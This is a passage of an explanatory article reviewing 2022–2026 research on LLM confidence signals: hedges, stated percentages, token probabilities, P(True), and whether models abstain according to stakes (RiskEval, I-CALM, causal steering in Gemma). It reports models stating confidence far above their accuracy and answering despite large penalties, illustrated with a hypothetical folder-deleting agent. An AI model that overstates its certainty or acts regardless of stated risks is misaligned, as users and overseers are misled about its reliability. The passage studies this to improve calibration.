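Strong models do make errors like this. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports tests on the entrance exam for American law schools. GPT-5 answered 97.4% of 77 official questions correctly. The leading models repeated their few errors in all five samples, so comparing the samples would not have revealed those errors.

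*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) describes the same problem on GPQA, a set of very hard four-option science questions. Several people ran the same questions separately, and in 28% of cases GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for all of them. Not all such errors reflect a firmly held false belief. Some questions seem to have a faulty answer key, and shuffling the options lowered accuracy, which suggests that a smaller model in the test was partly favoring certain letters.

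*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) cites research in which error detectors based on consistency did worse than chance on repeated errors. This is almost true by definition, because repeated errors score higher for consistency than many right answers do.

Repeated sampling is still useful when all errors are counted. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a small Apple model that runs on users' own devices and compared five repeated samples with signals that take less computation. Sampling separated right answers from wrong ones better than any of these signals, and on factual questions its AUROC was 0.19 higher than a combined confidence score's. The features a user could see in a confident answer were almost useless, with an AUROC of 0.55.

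### Some doubt or none

The difference between hedging and not hedging carries over from task to task. It was the only consistent part of Liu and Cohan's rankings, and accuracy also differs between hedged and unhedged answers.

*Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) sorted two models' hedges into three broad levels and checked the answers the models gave from their own knowledge.

| Wording | Qwen model, share right | Llama model, share right |
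|---|---|---|
| "I am confident", "certainly" | 80% | 71% |
| No hedge | 59% | 61% |
| "I believe", "likely" | 42% | 51% |
| "Not sure", "possibly" | 28% | 30% |

With levels this broad, both models had the same order of accuracy, at least on this one dataset. The percentages differed by up to nine points, so each model would need its own tally. Unhedged answers were right more often than doubtful ones but less often than those explicitly marked as certain. The Qwen model left out the hedge in 67% of its answers, and a missing hedge often just means that the answer includes no comment on confidence.

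Hedges show even less about how often a model is right when nobody asks for them. *Wrong with Confidence* (Sadi, Tasin and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models on 142 factual questions, each asked once in full and once with a key detail missing. For example, "Of which tribe of Red Indians was Geronimo a chief?" became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The models asked for clarification on about a third of the incomplete questions and guessed at the rest.

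Hedged answers were wrong more often (64%) than unhedged ones (40%). But 75% of the wrong answers had no hedge, and using hedges to predict errors gave an AUROC of 0.56, barely better than chance. The models hedged on 27% of their wrong guesses at incomplete questions and 22% of their wrong answers to complete ones. The difference wasn't significant, even though a missing detail is an obvious reason for doubt.

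Hedges may signal errors somewhat better than this, because Sadi and colleagues counted words such as "likely" as unhedged. Their questions were also designed to be unusually hard. Still, a program would have gained little by discarding every hedged answer and trusting the rest. That would have lowered the error rate among attempted answers only from about 44% to 40%.

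## Are stated percentages or token probabilities better guides than hedges?

Instead of relying on hedges, a program could ask the model for a percentage, or read the token probabilities if the provider supplies them. Either number usually separates right answers from wrong ones better than hedges the model adds unprompted. Which number works better depends on the model and on how researchers measure them. A program can't safely assume that either one equals the chance that an answer is right.

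### From token probabilities to a confidence score

An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the answer has T tokens, its length-normalised score is the T-th root of that product. For example, if an answer's three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95, the answer has a probability of 0.68 and a length-normalised score of 0.88.

Suppose the cleaning agent has to name the team that owns a folder, and the right answer is payroll. The probabilities below are invented, and each word counts as one token.

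| Answer | Probability | Length-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| "Payroll" | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| "The payroll team" | 0.30 | 0.67 |
| "Our payroll team" | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| "Marketing" | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The model puts 90% on payroll, but no single wording gets more than 0.40. Suppose a second folder has only two candidate owners, "Sales" at 0.60 and "Legal" at 0.40. The model puts only 60% on Sales, but that is still higher than the probability of any single payroll wording. A program that ranked the two folders' top answers by token probability would therefore treat the less certain one as more reliable. Length normalisation doesn't solve the problem. It ranks "The payroll team" above the more probable "Payroll", and the four scores add up to 1.75, so they aren't probabilities.

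The program could sample many answers and group them by meaning, which would give a figure close to 0.90 for payroll. Another method, P(True), takes less computation. The program shows the model the question and its proposed answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probabilities of those two words. If "True" gets 0.54 and "False" gets 0.36, with the rest on other tokens, the score is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.60. Multiple-choice questions avoid the wording problem because each answer is a single letter. The program reads the probabilities of A, B, C and D and rescales them to add up to 1.

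A stated percentage is also made of tokens, so a program can look at the probabilities of the numbers the model might have written. If "95" has a probability of 0.60, "80" has 0.25 and "50" has 0.15, the model will usually write 95, but the weighted average is 84.5. Some models split "95" into the tokens "9" and "5", so the program has to multiply the probability of "9" by the probability of "5" following it.

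### Why the early comparisons disagreed

Between 2022 and 2024, several teams compared these signals and reached different conclusions. The models they tested are obsolete, but the reasons for the disagreement still matter. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (Kim and Kang, 2026) revisits this work.

Kadavath and colleagues (2022) introduced P(True), and Lin and colleagues (2022) had a model state its confidence in its answers to maths questions. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that stated confidence was better calibrated than the models' probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that agreement among sampled answers did better than stated confidence, and Ni and colleagues (2024) found that token probabilities did better for less common questions.

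These teams measured different things. Tian's team couldn't get token probabilities, so it sampled ten answers and counted how often each came up, which gives a figure in steps of 0.1. Xiong's team also used sampling, but its prompt asked for a confidence rating along with the answer. Ni's team had token probabilities and read them under a prompt that asked the model to mark each answer as certain or uncertain. Kim and Kang reviewed 15 methods from 12 published comparisons. Nine of the methods took the model's probability under a prompt that didn't ask for confidence, and six under one that did.

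The models' training also matters. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, are fairly well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note that further training on human ratings worsens this calibration, even when it makes the answers more accurate. Tian's team tested models that had this further training, which would have favoured stated confidence over token probabilities.

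### One answer with two token probabilities

Kim and Kang then tested how much the way token probability is measured matters. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered questions from four datasets, giving 20 model-dataset pairs. The prompt asked for a best guess and the probability that it was correct. They kept each answer, its stated probability and its grade fixed, and changed only the text before the answer when they measured its token probability. One version used the bare question, and another used the original prompt, in which the answer follows the word "Guess:".

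| Signal | Average calibration error | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token probability after the bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token probability after the original prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 |

Stated confidence ranks the answers better than token probability in the first version and worse in the second, although the answers are the same. Switching versions moved the AUROC gap between the two signals by 0.189 on average, more than the average gap of 0.145 after the bare question. In eight of the 20 pairs, the better signal changed by a clear statistical margin. The shift also appeared in four larger models, the largest with 72 billion parameters.

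The calibration errors look the same in both versions only by coincidence. The average length-normalised token score was 0.149 after the bare question, usually too low, and 0.732 after the original prompt, always too high by a similar amount. Which score is better calibrated therefore depends largely on how many questions the model gets right. The higher scores were better calibrated in eight of the ten pairs with accuracy above 50% and in none of the pairs with accuracy below 50%.

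Most of the shift came from the instruction to give only a short guess. Adding it to the question raised the token AUROC from 0.549 to 0.722, while the request for a probability hardly affected the ranking. This is probably the wording problem again. After a bare question, a model may be about to start a full sentence, so a two-word answer gets a low probability even if the model would have given the same answer in a sentence. Kim and Kang's multiple-choice version fits this explanation. With single letters as answers, the shift in calibration error was small for four of the five models, and which signal had the higher AUROC never changed. But the bare prompt in that version also included an instruction to give only a letter, so the result doesn't confirm the explanation.

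For a developer, this means reading token probabilities under the same prompt that produced the answer and checking them against results from that prompt. In each context, a conversion table fitted there always did better than one fitted in the other context.

A model's stated confidence also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang replaced the model's guess with an answer of their choosing and let the model write only the probability. On TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, the standard form of a right answer got 11 points more confidence than another accepted form of the same answer. Whether the answer was right made less difference. The standard form got 7 points more than a plausible wrong answer, and the other accepted form got 2 points less than the wrong answer.

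### Why stated percentages bunch near the top

Models asked for a number from 0 to 100 use very little of the scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, tested six models on general knowledge, school maths and common misconceptions. The three most frequent numbers made up 78% to 92% of each model's ratings.

| Model | Most common rating | How often it gave this rating | Share right at this rating |
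|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 95 | 42% | 85% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 68% | 79% |
| Qwen3-235B | 95 | 51% | 83% |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick | 90 | 36% | 79% |

If a stated confidence of 95% were accurate, it would justify acting when a mistake does up to 19 times as much harm as a success does good. When GPT-5.2 states 95%, its actual success rate justifies acting only up to a ratio of about 5.7. An accurate 100% would justify acting however harmful a mistake would be, but when Gemini 3.1 Pro states 100%, the limit is about 3.8.

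The paper also reports AUROC values between 0.74 and 0.88, but at least some of these can't be right. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 78% of the time overall and 79% of the time when it gave the maximum rating, so that rating is almost useless for telling which answers are right. Two thirds of its answers got the maximum rating, so its AUROC can't be much above 0.6, yet the paper reports 0.79. The models also answered without reasoning first, which probably explains why GPT-5.2 got only 78% of the school maths problems right.

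Part of the bunching comes from models' tendency to produce round numbers. When Dai and Wang changed the scale to run from 0 to 73, 77% of GPT-5.2's ratings were still multiples of five. When the scale ran from 60 to 100, the ratings still clustered near the top. In two open models, multiples of five accounted for more than 92% of the probability among the most likely next tokens. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers occur in training text.

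That explains why the numbers are round but not why they are high. It is reasonable for them to be somewhat high, since a model gives the answer it rates most likely, but the training that turns a base model into a chatbot seems to raise them further. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) reports that the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B stated an average confidence of 88%, while the base version averaged 52% or less on every dataset.

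In *Wired for Overconfidence*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) looked for the parts of a model that raise its stated confidence. They took wrong answers from two models with 3 billion parameters and replaced each with the right answer, changing nothing else in the text. In some cases this made high ratings *less* likely, which means the models had tended to rate their wrong answer higher than the right one. The researchers traced the effect in these cases to less than 0.6% of the connections between the models' components, mostly in the middle and later layers. Cutting those connections removed about three quarters of the bias towards high ratings. Because the researchers picked cases that showed the effect strongly, the experiment explains how such overconfidence arises but not how common it is.

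In very small models, the bunching can make stated confidence nearly useless. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, found that Gemma 3 4B gave a near-maximum rating to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, and its ratings had an AUROC of 0.554. Token probabilities are a better guide for a model of this size. The spread of the model's probabilities over the first token of its answer had an AUROC of 0.701 on the same questions.

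### Where stated confidence comes from

A model's internal activity can contain better information about its accuracy than the confidence it states. Miao and Ungar tested this in three families of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. At any point in a text, a model's internal state is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be pictured as a point in a space with that many dimensions. A linear probe finds the direction in that space along which a quantity such as accuracy rises most predictably.

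Miao and Ungar had each model answer every question 50 times and fitted one probe to the share of right answers. They fitted a second probe to the confidence the model stated when asked for a rating without a solution. In Qwen2.5-7B, the first probe accounted for up to 55% of the variation in accuracy on new questions, and the second for up to 85% of the variation in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' directions stayed below 0.04 in every layer, on a scale where 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and −1 opposite directions.

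The model's internal state contained a usable estimate of its accuracy, but its stated number depended on something largely separate. The near-right angle between the two directions is less striking than it sounds, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to a right angle. It shows that the two signals are unrelated, not that they conflict. The probes also came from different prompts, and a single direction can miss overlap elsewhere. Miao and Ungar looked for such overlap by comparing sets of ten directions for each quantity, and found hardly more overlap than between random sets.

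Miao and Ungar also report that the two directions became opposed, with a similarity of −0.63, when one prompt asked for both a rating and a solution. They call this "reasoning contamination", but the prompt asked for the rating first, and they measured the activity at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning. The wording of the prompt must have caused the change. They then adjusted stated confidence to match the internal estimate.

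In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) found a closer link between a model's answer and its stated confidence. Using mainly trivia questions, they tested whether Gemma 3 27B works out its confidence when asked for it or has already done so by then. A model reads text in order, so its activity at the line break after an answer can't depend on a request that comes later. When the researchers copied that activity from a question with low stated confidence into one with high stated confidence, the stated confidence fell, even though the question and answer hadn't changed. Copying the activity at the next token had no such effect. The model had apparently formed its confidence while finishing the answer and retrieved it when asked.

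This stored confidence mostly didn't duplicate the token probabilities. Six measures based on token probability together accounted for 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break accounted for 38%. Stated confidence was no more accurate than the average token probability, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75. But the small overlap suggests that each contains information the other lacks, so a program with access to both might do better by combining them.

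Some of the conflict between the two papers comes from timing. Miao and Ungar measured activity before the model had written an answer, when a rating could only predict success. Kumaran and colleagues measured it once there was an answer to assess. This is a reason to ask an agent for its confidence after it reaches a conclusion.

### What readers pick up from the text

Most people see neither a percentage nor a token probability and judge an answer by its explanation instead. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) measured how much worse their judgments are as a result. Participants read a question and a model's explanation of its answer, then estimated the chance that the answer was right. The table compares how well their estimates and the model's own probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones.

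| Model and questions | AUROC of the model's probability | AUROC of readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o mini, short answers | 0.781 | 0.592 |

For the short answers, the model's probability is a P(True) score. The readers did only slightly better than chance, and on the multiple-choice questions they generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Few of them knew the subjects, so they had to rely mostly on the text.

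In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of GPT-3.5's explanations. The long ones had a median of 115 words, the short ones had a median of 34, and a third kind had only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in an answer when the explanation was longer, but they were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (their AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence). An agent's long justification for deleting a folder is therefore no reason to trust the deletion more.

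The same experiment also showed that hedges can convey a model's confidence to people when the wording is tied to its probability. Each explanation began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", whatever the model's actual probability. Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the cases in which the phrase happened to match that probability. In those cases, the readers' estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The readers' own answers to the questions didn't become more accurate, however. The models tested are now old, and newer ones may write more informative explanations.

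### When the answer is an action

Developers may not be able to get token probabilities, since most deployed models don't expose them, according to Kumaran and colleagues. Published calibration figures are also scarce. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports for nine recent models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found none that reported calibration. Developers who want to know how often a model is right when it says it is 95% sure have to measure it themselves.

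Even with full access, token probabilities are misleading when a model reasons before it answers. Suppose the cleaning agent's reasoning leads to "unused" in 60% of runs and "in use" in the other 40%, and the agent then writes whichever conclusion it has reached with a probability of 0.99. Every run looks almost certain. The probability that matters averages over all the reasoning the model might have produced:

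p(unused) = 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.01 ≈ 0.60.

A program can't read this figure from a single run. It has to repeat the reasoning several times and count how often each conclusion appears, which is sampling consistency and takes just as much computation. In Miao and Ungar's maths test, where models worked step by step, the token probability of the answer had a calibration error of 68 to 75 points, compared with 15 to 36 for stated confidence. One would expect token-probability errors that large if the probabilities were close to 100% and most of the answers were wrong.

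Agents add another difficulty, because much of what they write is tool calls, text that runs a command or operates another program. The probability of that text is not the probability that the call will achieve its goal. An agent that has just written a folder's name will copy it into the delete command with a probability close to 1, whether or not anyone uses the folder. A command that is certain to work can also have a low probability, because several commands may delete the same folder equally well and split the probability between them, like the three wordings of "payroll".

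Kim and Kang, Dai and Wang, and Steyvers and colleagues all graded answers to questions, so their results don't show how well stated percentages or token probabilities predict whether a command will do what the agent intended. Asking the model whether the command will delete only unused files, and reading the probability of "True", at least gives a probability for the right event. But the answer depends on what the model has seen, so an agent that had read the wrong server's records would still answer "True" with high probability.

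## Do models act on the confidence they state?

Suppose the cleaning agent says it is 85% sure that a folder is unused, and it has been told that a wrong deletion loses ten times as many points as a correct one gains. The action threshold is then 91%, so leaving the folder alone is consistent with the agent's stated confidence, whether or not the 85% is accurate.

### Penalties from 0.1 to 100

Wang and colleagues built RiskEval to test whether models act on the confidence they state. Under the scoring rules in each prompt, a right answer earned 1 point, "ABSTAIN" earned 0, and a wrong answer lost between 0.1 and 100 points. The model either gave its best answer with a numerical confidence or abstained. The prompt didn't include a threshold, so the model had to work out how confident it needed to be to answer.

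The test covered ten models, many of them small or inexpensive, such as GPT-5-mini and Gemini-3-Flash. They answered school maths problems (GSM8K), graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond) and expert-level questions (Humanity's Last Exam). On Humanity's Last Exam, the share of questions they declined hardly changed as the penalty rose a thousandfold. Their stated confidence also stayed flat, as it should, since the penalty doesn't change the chance of being right. Telling the models to abstain if their confidence was too low made almost no difference.

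Wang and colleagues also counted how often a model's choice to answer or abstain agreed with the threshold, assuming its stated confidence was accurate. On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 or more, agreement ranged from 12% for DeepSeek-V3.2 in its reasoning mode to 62% for Gemini-2.5-Flash. Gemini-2.5-Flash often stated such high confidence that answering was the consistent choice, even though most of its answers were wrong, so the 62% isn't a sign of good judgement.

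### Letting ordinary code decide

The paper's remedy is to have outside code decide whether to answer. The model still states its confidence, but the code withholds the answer if that confidence is below the threshold. These are the results on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over the penalties of 10 or more.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Calibration error | Score, model decides | Score, code decides |
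|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.89 | 0.50 | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 0.85 | 0.73 | −0.78 | −0.46 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.67 | 0.58 | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5-nano | 0.51 | 0.48 | −0.69 | −0.004 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.91 | 0.84 | −0.85 | −0.17 |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 0.77 | 0.79 | −0.84 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.85 | 0.74 | −0.80 | −0.12 |
| Gemma-3n-E4B | 0.88 | 0.85 | −0.86 | −0.30 |
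| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 0.76 | 0.47 | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 0.94 | 0.82 | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Each score is the average number of points per question, divided by 1 plus the penalty so that scores under different penalties are on the same scale. The code improved every model's score, often by a lot. But every score in the last column is still below zero, which is what a program that never answered would have scored.

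A little algebra shows why. If a model answers a share s of the questions and gets a fraction a of those right, it earns s × (a − (1 − a)L) points per question at a penalty of L. Dividing by 1 + L gives

score = s × (a − L/(1 + L)),

or the share answered times the gap between accuracy and the action threshold. A positive score requires the answers that get through to be right more often than the threshold demands, which here means at least 91% of the time.

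The models' stated confidence was far from their actual accuracy. For example, when code decided which of Gemini-2.5-Flash's answers to let through, it passed only those with a stated confidence of 91% or more, but at most 53% of them were correct. The model scored −0.46, which puts accuracy 46 points below the threshold if every answer passed (s = 1), and lower still if fewer did.

GPT-5-nano came nearest to zero because its average stated confidence was only 51%, so the code presumably withheld nearly all its answers. Much of the improvement in the table comes from withholding answers to questions that the models mostly get wrong, which a program can do without a confidence signal.

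### Do the models know their uncertainty but fail to use it?

Wang and colleagues conclude that models often "know" their own uncertainty but don't turn it into a sensible policy. The evidence that they lack a sensible policy is strong, because they barely adjusted to the stakes. But the claim that they "know" their uncertainty doesn't hold on Humanity's Last Exam, at least judging by the confidence they stated, which had calibration errors between 0.47 and 0.85. With errors that large, a model that followed its stated confidence perfectly would still have lost points.

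Some models' confidence helped distinguish their better answers from their worse ones. Gemini-3-Flash got roughly 39% of the questions right, an estimate based on its average confidence and calibration error. Wang and colleagues discarded its least confident answers in steps and averaged the accuracy of the remaining answers across all possible cut-offs. That average was 53%, so its confidence ranked the answers better than chance, even though it was far too high. For GPT-4.1-mini, the same average was 5%, slightly below its estimated accuracy, so its confidence didn't help rank the answers.

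The claim has more support on GPQA Diamond, where the calibration error was 0.06 for Gemini-3-Flash and below 0.27 for every model except Gemma-3n-E4B. Averaged over all penalties, having outside code apply the threshold raised all ten scores, and nine of them were above zero. But at penalties of 10 or more, the best score was only 0.007, little better than never answering, even though the models' confidence was fairly well calibrated.

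On the school maths problems, the code changed the average scores by less than 0.01 either way. GPT-5-nano's score fell slightly because the model was right about 97% of the time but stated an average confidence of 81%, so the code withheld correct answers. Taking the decision away from the model therefore isn't enough. Someone must first correct its stated confidence, and the correction must suit the task, because GPT-5-nano was much too confident on one set of questions and not confident enough on another.

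### Evidence that confidence does drive abstention

Kumaran and colleagues seem to find the opposite when they strengthen and weaken Gemma 3 27B's internal confidence signal. They tested GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B in four phases on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

In phase 1, the models had to pick one of the four options. The researchers used another 1,000 questions to rescale the models' probabilities so that they matched accuracy, then recorded the rescaled probability of the chosen option as "calibrated confidence". In a separate query, they asked the models for a confidence class.

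Phase 2 repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o had answered 63.7% of the questions correctly in phase 1. In phase 2 it answered 30.0% correctly and 13.4% wrongly, and abstained on the other 56.6%. Its phase 1 confidence predicted when it would abstain. A 10-point rise in confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points. This effect was roughly ten times that of the question's difficulty, the question's topic or how easily Wikipedia supplied relevant text. GPT-4o abstained half the time when its confidence was 77%, and Gemma did so at 38%.

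Confidence was the best predictor of GPT-4o's choices, but not a very good one. A model based on confidence alone had a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 means perfect prediction. By being cautious, GPT-4o gave up 33.7 percentage points of right answers to avoid 22.9 points of wrong ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a wrong answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a right one does good.

In Phase 3, the researchers intervened on Gemma only, using 500 of the questions. They took 25 questions on which Gemma's best answer was far more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the two probabilities were close. They subtracted the average internal activity of the second group from that of the first, then either added this difference to Gemma's activity on new questions or subtracted it. Gemma normally abstained on about 28% of the questions. At the strongest settings, the rate fell to 7.0%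 when they added the difference and rose to 66.5% when they subtracted it.

This is good evidence that something inside the model controls abstention, but weaker evidence that it is an estimate of how likely the model is to be right. The researchers chose the two groups by how strongly Gemma favoured answering over abstaining, so the difference between them could reflect a readiness to answer as much as confidence in the answer. Accuracy also changed little with the setting. When Gemma answered a third of the questions, 59.2% of its answers were right, and when it answered 93% of them, 53.7% were right.

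Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift of confidence from "abstain" to the real answers, and 26% to a change in the rule that links confidence to abstaining. The 67% is less informative than it sounds because Gemma picked whichever option had the highest probability, so moving probability away from "abstain" is nearly the same as abstaining less.

In phase 4, the prompt told the models to rate their confidence silently and answer only if it was above a given threshold, which ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10. The threshold and GPT-4o's phase 1 confidence had about equal effects on whether it answered. But GPT-4o didn't apply the threshold literally. When its calibrated confidence was 80%, it abstained half the time at a threshold of 46%. Each 10-point increase in the threshold raised the accuracy of the remaining answers by only about 1 point.

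### How both results can hold

Kumaran and colleagues tested whether confidence influences which questions a model declines, but did not vary the penalty for an error. RiskEval varied that penalty and tested whether the confidence level below which a model declines changed with it. A model that always declines the 5% of questions it is least confident about would show an effect of confidence in the first experiment but fail the second.

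The instructions also differed a great deal. In phase 2, the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct answer and that it was "better to be safe than sorry", although every question had one. RiskEval's standard prompt gave only the scoring and asked for the model's best answer. When a later study, *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), removed a similar warning, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 72% to 35% on the same questions. Phase 4 also gave the models the threshold, which models in RiskEval had to derive from the penalty.

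Two models in the causal study rarely abstained, much like those in RiskEval. Llama 3.1 70B abstained on only 4% of the questions in phase 2, so the researchers left it out of the analysis. Gemma did not follow the first version of the phase 4 prompt and abstained less than 5% of the time at most thresholds, so they tried 20 paraphrases and kept the one that produced the most abstention at a threshold of 100%. The results for these prompts therefore describe models that already tended to abstain.

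The task may matter too. Kumaran and colleagues had most of the models reply with a single digit and no reasoning, and one of the digits meant abstaining. Models in RiskEval could write at length before answering or abstaining. But multiple choice can't be the whole explanation, because GPQA Diamond is also multiple choice and models answered too often there as well.

Finally, the causal study and RiskEval held confidence to different standards. The causal study mainly used token probabilities that the researchers had already corrected, and tested whether lower values went with more abstention. RiskEval took uncorrected stated percentages literally and compared them with an exact threshold. Lower confidence can easily go with more abstention even if the model doesn't abstain exactly when its confidence falls below the threshold.

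Most likely, a model's confidence helps determine which questions it declines, while the wording of the prompt largely determines how many. Announcing a penalty seems to have only a weak effect on that number.

### Confidence in an answer, or readiness to give it?

Kumaran's later study, from June 2026, examined what stated confidence measures. Each model answered a question, then rated its confidence in a separate query. It then saw its answer again and chose whether to show it to a user or abstain. The earlier steps did not mention this choice. Of the seven models, Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B and GPT-4o answered without reasoning, Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2 and GPT-oss-120B answered with it, and Qwen 3 235B was tested both ways. The questions came from four datasets, up to the difficulty of Humanity's Last Exam.

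For each combination of model, dataset and prompt, Kumaran used AUROC to measure how well stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, and how well it separated answers the model later gave from those it withheld. The AUROC for given versus withheld answers was higher by 0.16 on average over 46 combinations. When calibrated token probabilities were used instead of stated confidence, the two AUROCs were about equal. In the models that answered without reasoning, token probabilities also separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did, with AUROCs of 0.62 to 0.80 compared with 0.50 to 0.68.

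The gap alone doesn't prove much, as Kumaran acknowledges. If a model withholds every answer it rates below 70%, its ratings will predict its choices perfectly, even if they are only a poor estimate of correctness. To rule this out, he removed the part of stated confidence that token probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but did not predict correctness (0.49). He concludes that stated confidence partly measures the model's readiness to commit to its answer.

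That conclusion goes somewhat beyond the test, which can't distinguish a readiness to commit from a mistaken belief. If a model wrongly believes that an answer is right, for reasons that its token probabilities don't reflect, it will both rate the answer highly and choose to give it. The remainder will then predict the model's choice but not whether the answer is correct.

In Gemma 4 31B, a linear probe of the model's internal activity just after it answered predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, even though the model had not yet seen the prompt offering that option. A similar probe for correctness reached only 0.66. Kumaran also changed the activity along the direction linked to stated confidence, after removing that direction's overlap with token probability. Pushing the activity towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more. Pushing it towards high confidence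 had less effect, perhaps because the model abstained on only 15% of questions to begin with. In Gemma 3, the directions for stated confidence and token probability were too similar to separate.

It makes little difference whether the cleaning agent's high stated confidence comes from a mistaken belief or a readiness to act. A developer who checks only whether an agent's actions match its stated confidence could approve an agent that is consistently wrong.

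### Rewarding "I don't know"

RiskEval gave no points for abstaining. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that rewards it. A right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.4, so answering is worthwhile when the probability of being right is at least 0.70. The model must also state its confidence between 0 and 1, and the prompt lists five principles, such as telling the truth and making no assumptions without evidence. After "I don't know", the model still has to give its best guess, which lets the researchers check whether the answers it withheld were wrong.

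The main test used PopQA, a set of factual questions, many about obscure subjects. The table compares the I-CALM prompt with a plain question and with a cut-off on stated confidence. For the cut-off, the researchers used a prompt without payoffs or principles and kept the most confident answers, the same number as I-CALM produced. The last column is calculated from the paper's figures using I-CALM's payoffs.

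| Model | Answered with I-CALM | Wrong, plain question | Wrong, I-CALM | Wrong, cut-off | Points per question, I-CALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 56% | 53% | 36% | 32% | 0.34 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 71% | 44% | 32% | 33% | 0.37 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45% | 68% | 52% | 57% | 0.21 |

The "wrong" columns give the share of wrong answers among those the model gave. The prompt clearly reduced this share by making the models decline more often when their answers were wrong. GPT-5 mini, for example, withheld 64% of its wrong answers and 19% of its right ones. But the plain cut-off did slightly better for GPT-5 mini, so letting that model make the decision had no advantage beyond better-calibrated confidence.

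All three models would also have earned more by saying "I don't know" to everything, which pays 0.40 per question. This is the same problem as in RiskEval, though much milder. GPT-5 mini beat 0.40 with a simpler prompt that didn't mention points and only told it to say "I don't know" if it truly didn't know. It then answered 29% of the questions, got 22% of those wrong and would have earned about 0.45 per question. The same prompt made Llama-3-8B decline 99.8% of the questions, so it isn't a general solution.

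Zong and colleagues then gave GPT-5 mini extreme payoffs, apparently without the five principles. The second column shows what a model that maximised its points would do.

| Right / wrong / "I don't know" | Answer if the probability is at least | Wrong answers withheld | Right answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.70 | 48% | 90% |
| +100 / −1 / +0.4 | 0.01 | 40% | 94% |
| +1 / −100 / +0.4 | 0.99 | 47% | 91% |
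| +1 / −1 / +40 | never | 78% | 68% |

Multiplying the penalty by 100 had almost no effect, as in RiskEval. Multiplying the reward for abstaining by 100 had a large effect, but GPT-5 mini still gave 68% of its right answers when each earned 1 point and "I don't know" would have earned 40. The model evidently wasn't calculating expected points. A large reward for abstaining may work more like a hint that abstaining is acceptable, which would also explain why the safety warning affected GPT-4o so strongly.

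Asking for a confidence rating also changed whether the model answered or abstained. When the researchers removed that request from the full prompt, GPT-5 mini answered 25% of the questions instead of 56%, and its abstentions were less well targeted. A developer who adds a confidence field to an agent's output just for logging may therefore change how often the agent acts.

Zong and colleagues repeated the comparison with five models on three sets of factual questions. In 14 of the 15 combinations, the full prompt was better at making models abstain where they would have been wrong than the versions that left out either the principles or the reward for abstaining. All the tasks were short questions with one right answer, and none of the models was among the strongest available in late 2026. The results suggest that writing "a wrong deletion is 100 times worse than a missed one" into the cleaning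 agent's prompt is a poor safeguard, because GPT-5 mini and the models in RiskEval received almost exactly that information and kept answering.

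## Can prompting or training make hedges trustworthy?

Ordinary code can make the final decision, but it needs a reliable signal from the model. AI companies have published guidance on how their models should express doubt. Researchers have tried to improve hedges through better prompts, further training and changes to a model's internal activity as it writes.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask for

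OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the document around five values. One is honesty, which includes being truthful about what the model is unsure of, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover.

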